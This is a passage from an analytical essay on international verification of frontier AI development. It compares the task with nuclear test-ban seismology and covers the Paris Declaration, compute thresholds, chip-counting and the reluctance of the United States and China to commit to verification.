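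The declaration would give a technical group a purpose but very little to work on. It is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to enikos.gr's *AI*, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities against declared quantities of material. An AI agency would need its own agreed quantities before it could inspect anything, so it would make sense to run the trials first.

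The Paris Declaration is more practical. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a standard format for publishing results and a shared public collection of tests. Britain and France, which were not among the original signatories in September, joined. AISI had already agreed in May to share evaluation methods and research findings with its Australian counterpart, and it announced further cooperation with Germany in June. These agreements should make test scores easier to compare, but they do little to improve the checks on chips and computation, where joint trials would probably achieve more.

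### Speed, ownership and the missing mandate

The seismologists had almost eighteen years before treaty negotiations began, but AI changes too fast to allow that much time. In early 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were already ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length would grow about 34-fold during a two-year trial, making the test useless long before the trial ended.

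Power meters and chip counts would stay useful longer, which is another reason to start with them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover equally dangerous models, and the smaller sites that could then exceed it are harder to find. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A group that took ten years to perfect checks on a limit of 10²⁷ might find that the limit no longer mattered.

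Private ownership is a harder problem for AI than it was for seismology, where governments or scientific institutes ran most of the stations. Companies own most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading models, and they have secrets to protect from both competitors and foreign governments. A state could require them by law to admit inspectors if it were willing to do so. A company can also volunteer for a trial without waiting for a treaty, and the Paris signatures suggest that some might.

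The most serious objection is that neither the United States nor China has given anyone a mandate to work on verification. In September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, in the words of Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thought the country was at least a year ahead and added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, "I'm not looking to open it up."

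Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would share good practice in testing advanced models (details in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). This plan is the closest they have come to joint technical work. The meeting, held days after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology, produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The two leaders' understanding on human control of military decisions appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same week, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

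Other countries could start without the United States and China. The Soviet Union missed the first meeting of the seismologists' group in 1976 and joined within a year. Canada, Japan, Britain and France have the experts to test power sensors and reruns, and American companies could lend them equipment. But in 1976 the superpowers had already accepted limits on nuclear testing and were about to negotiate a full ban. A group that started now would be developing ways to verify a limit on training runs that neither the United States nor China has proposed.
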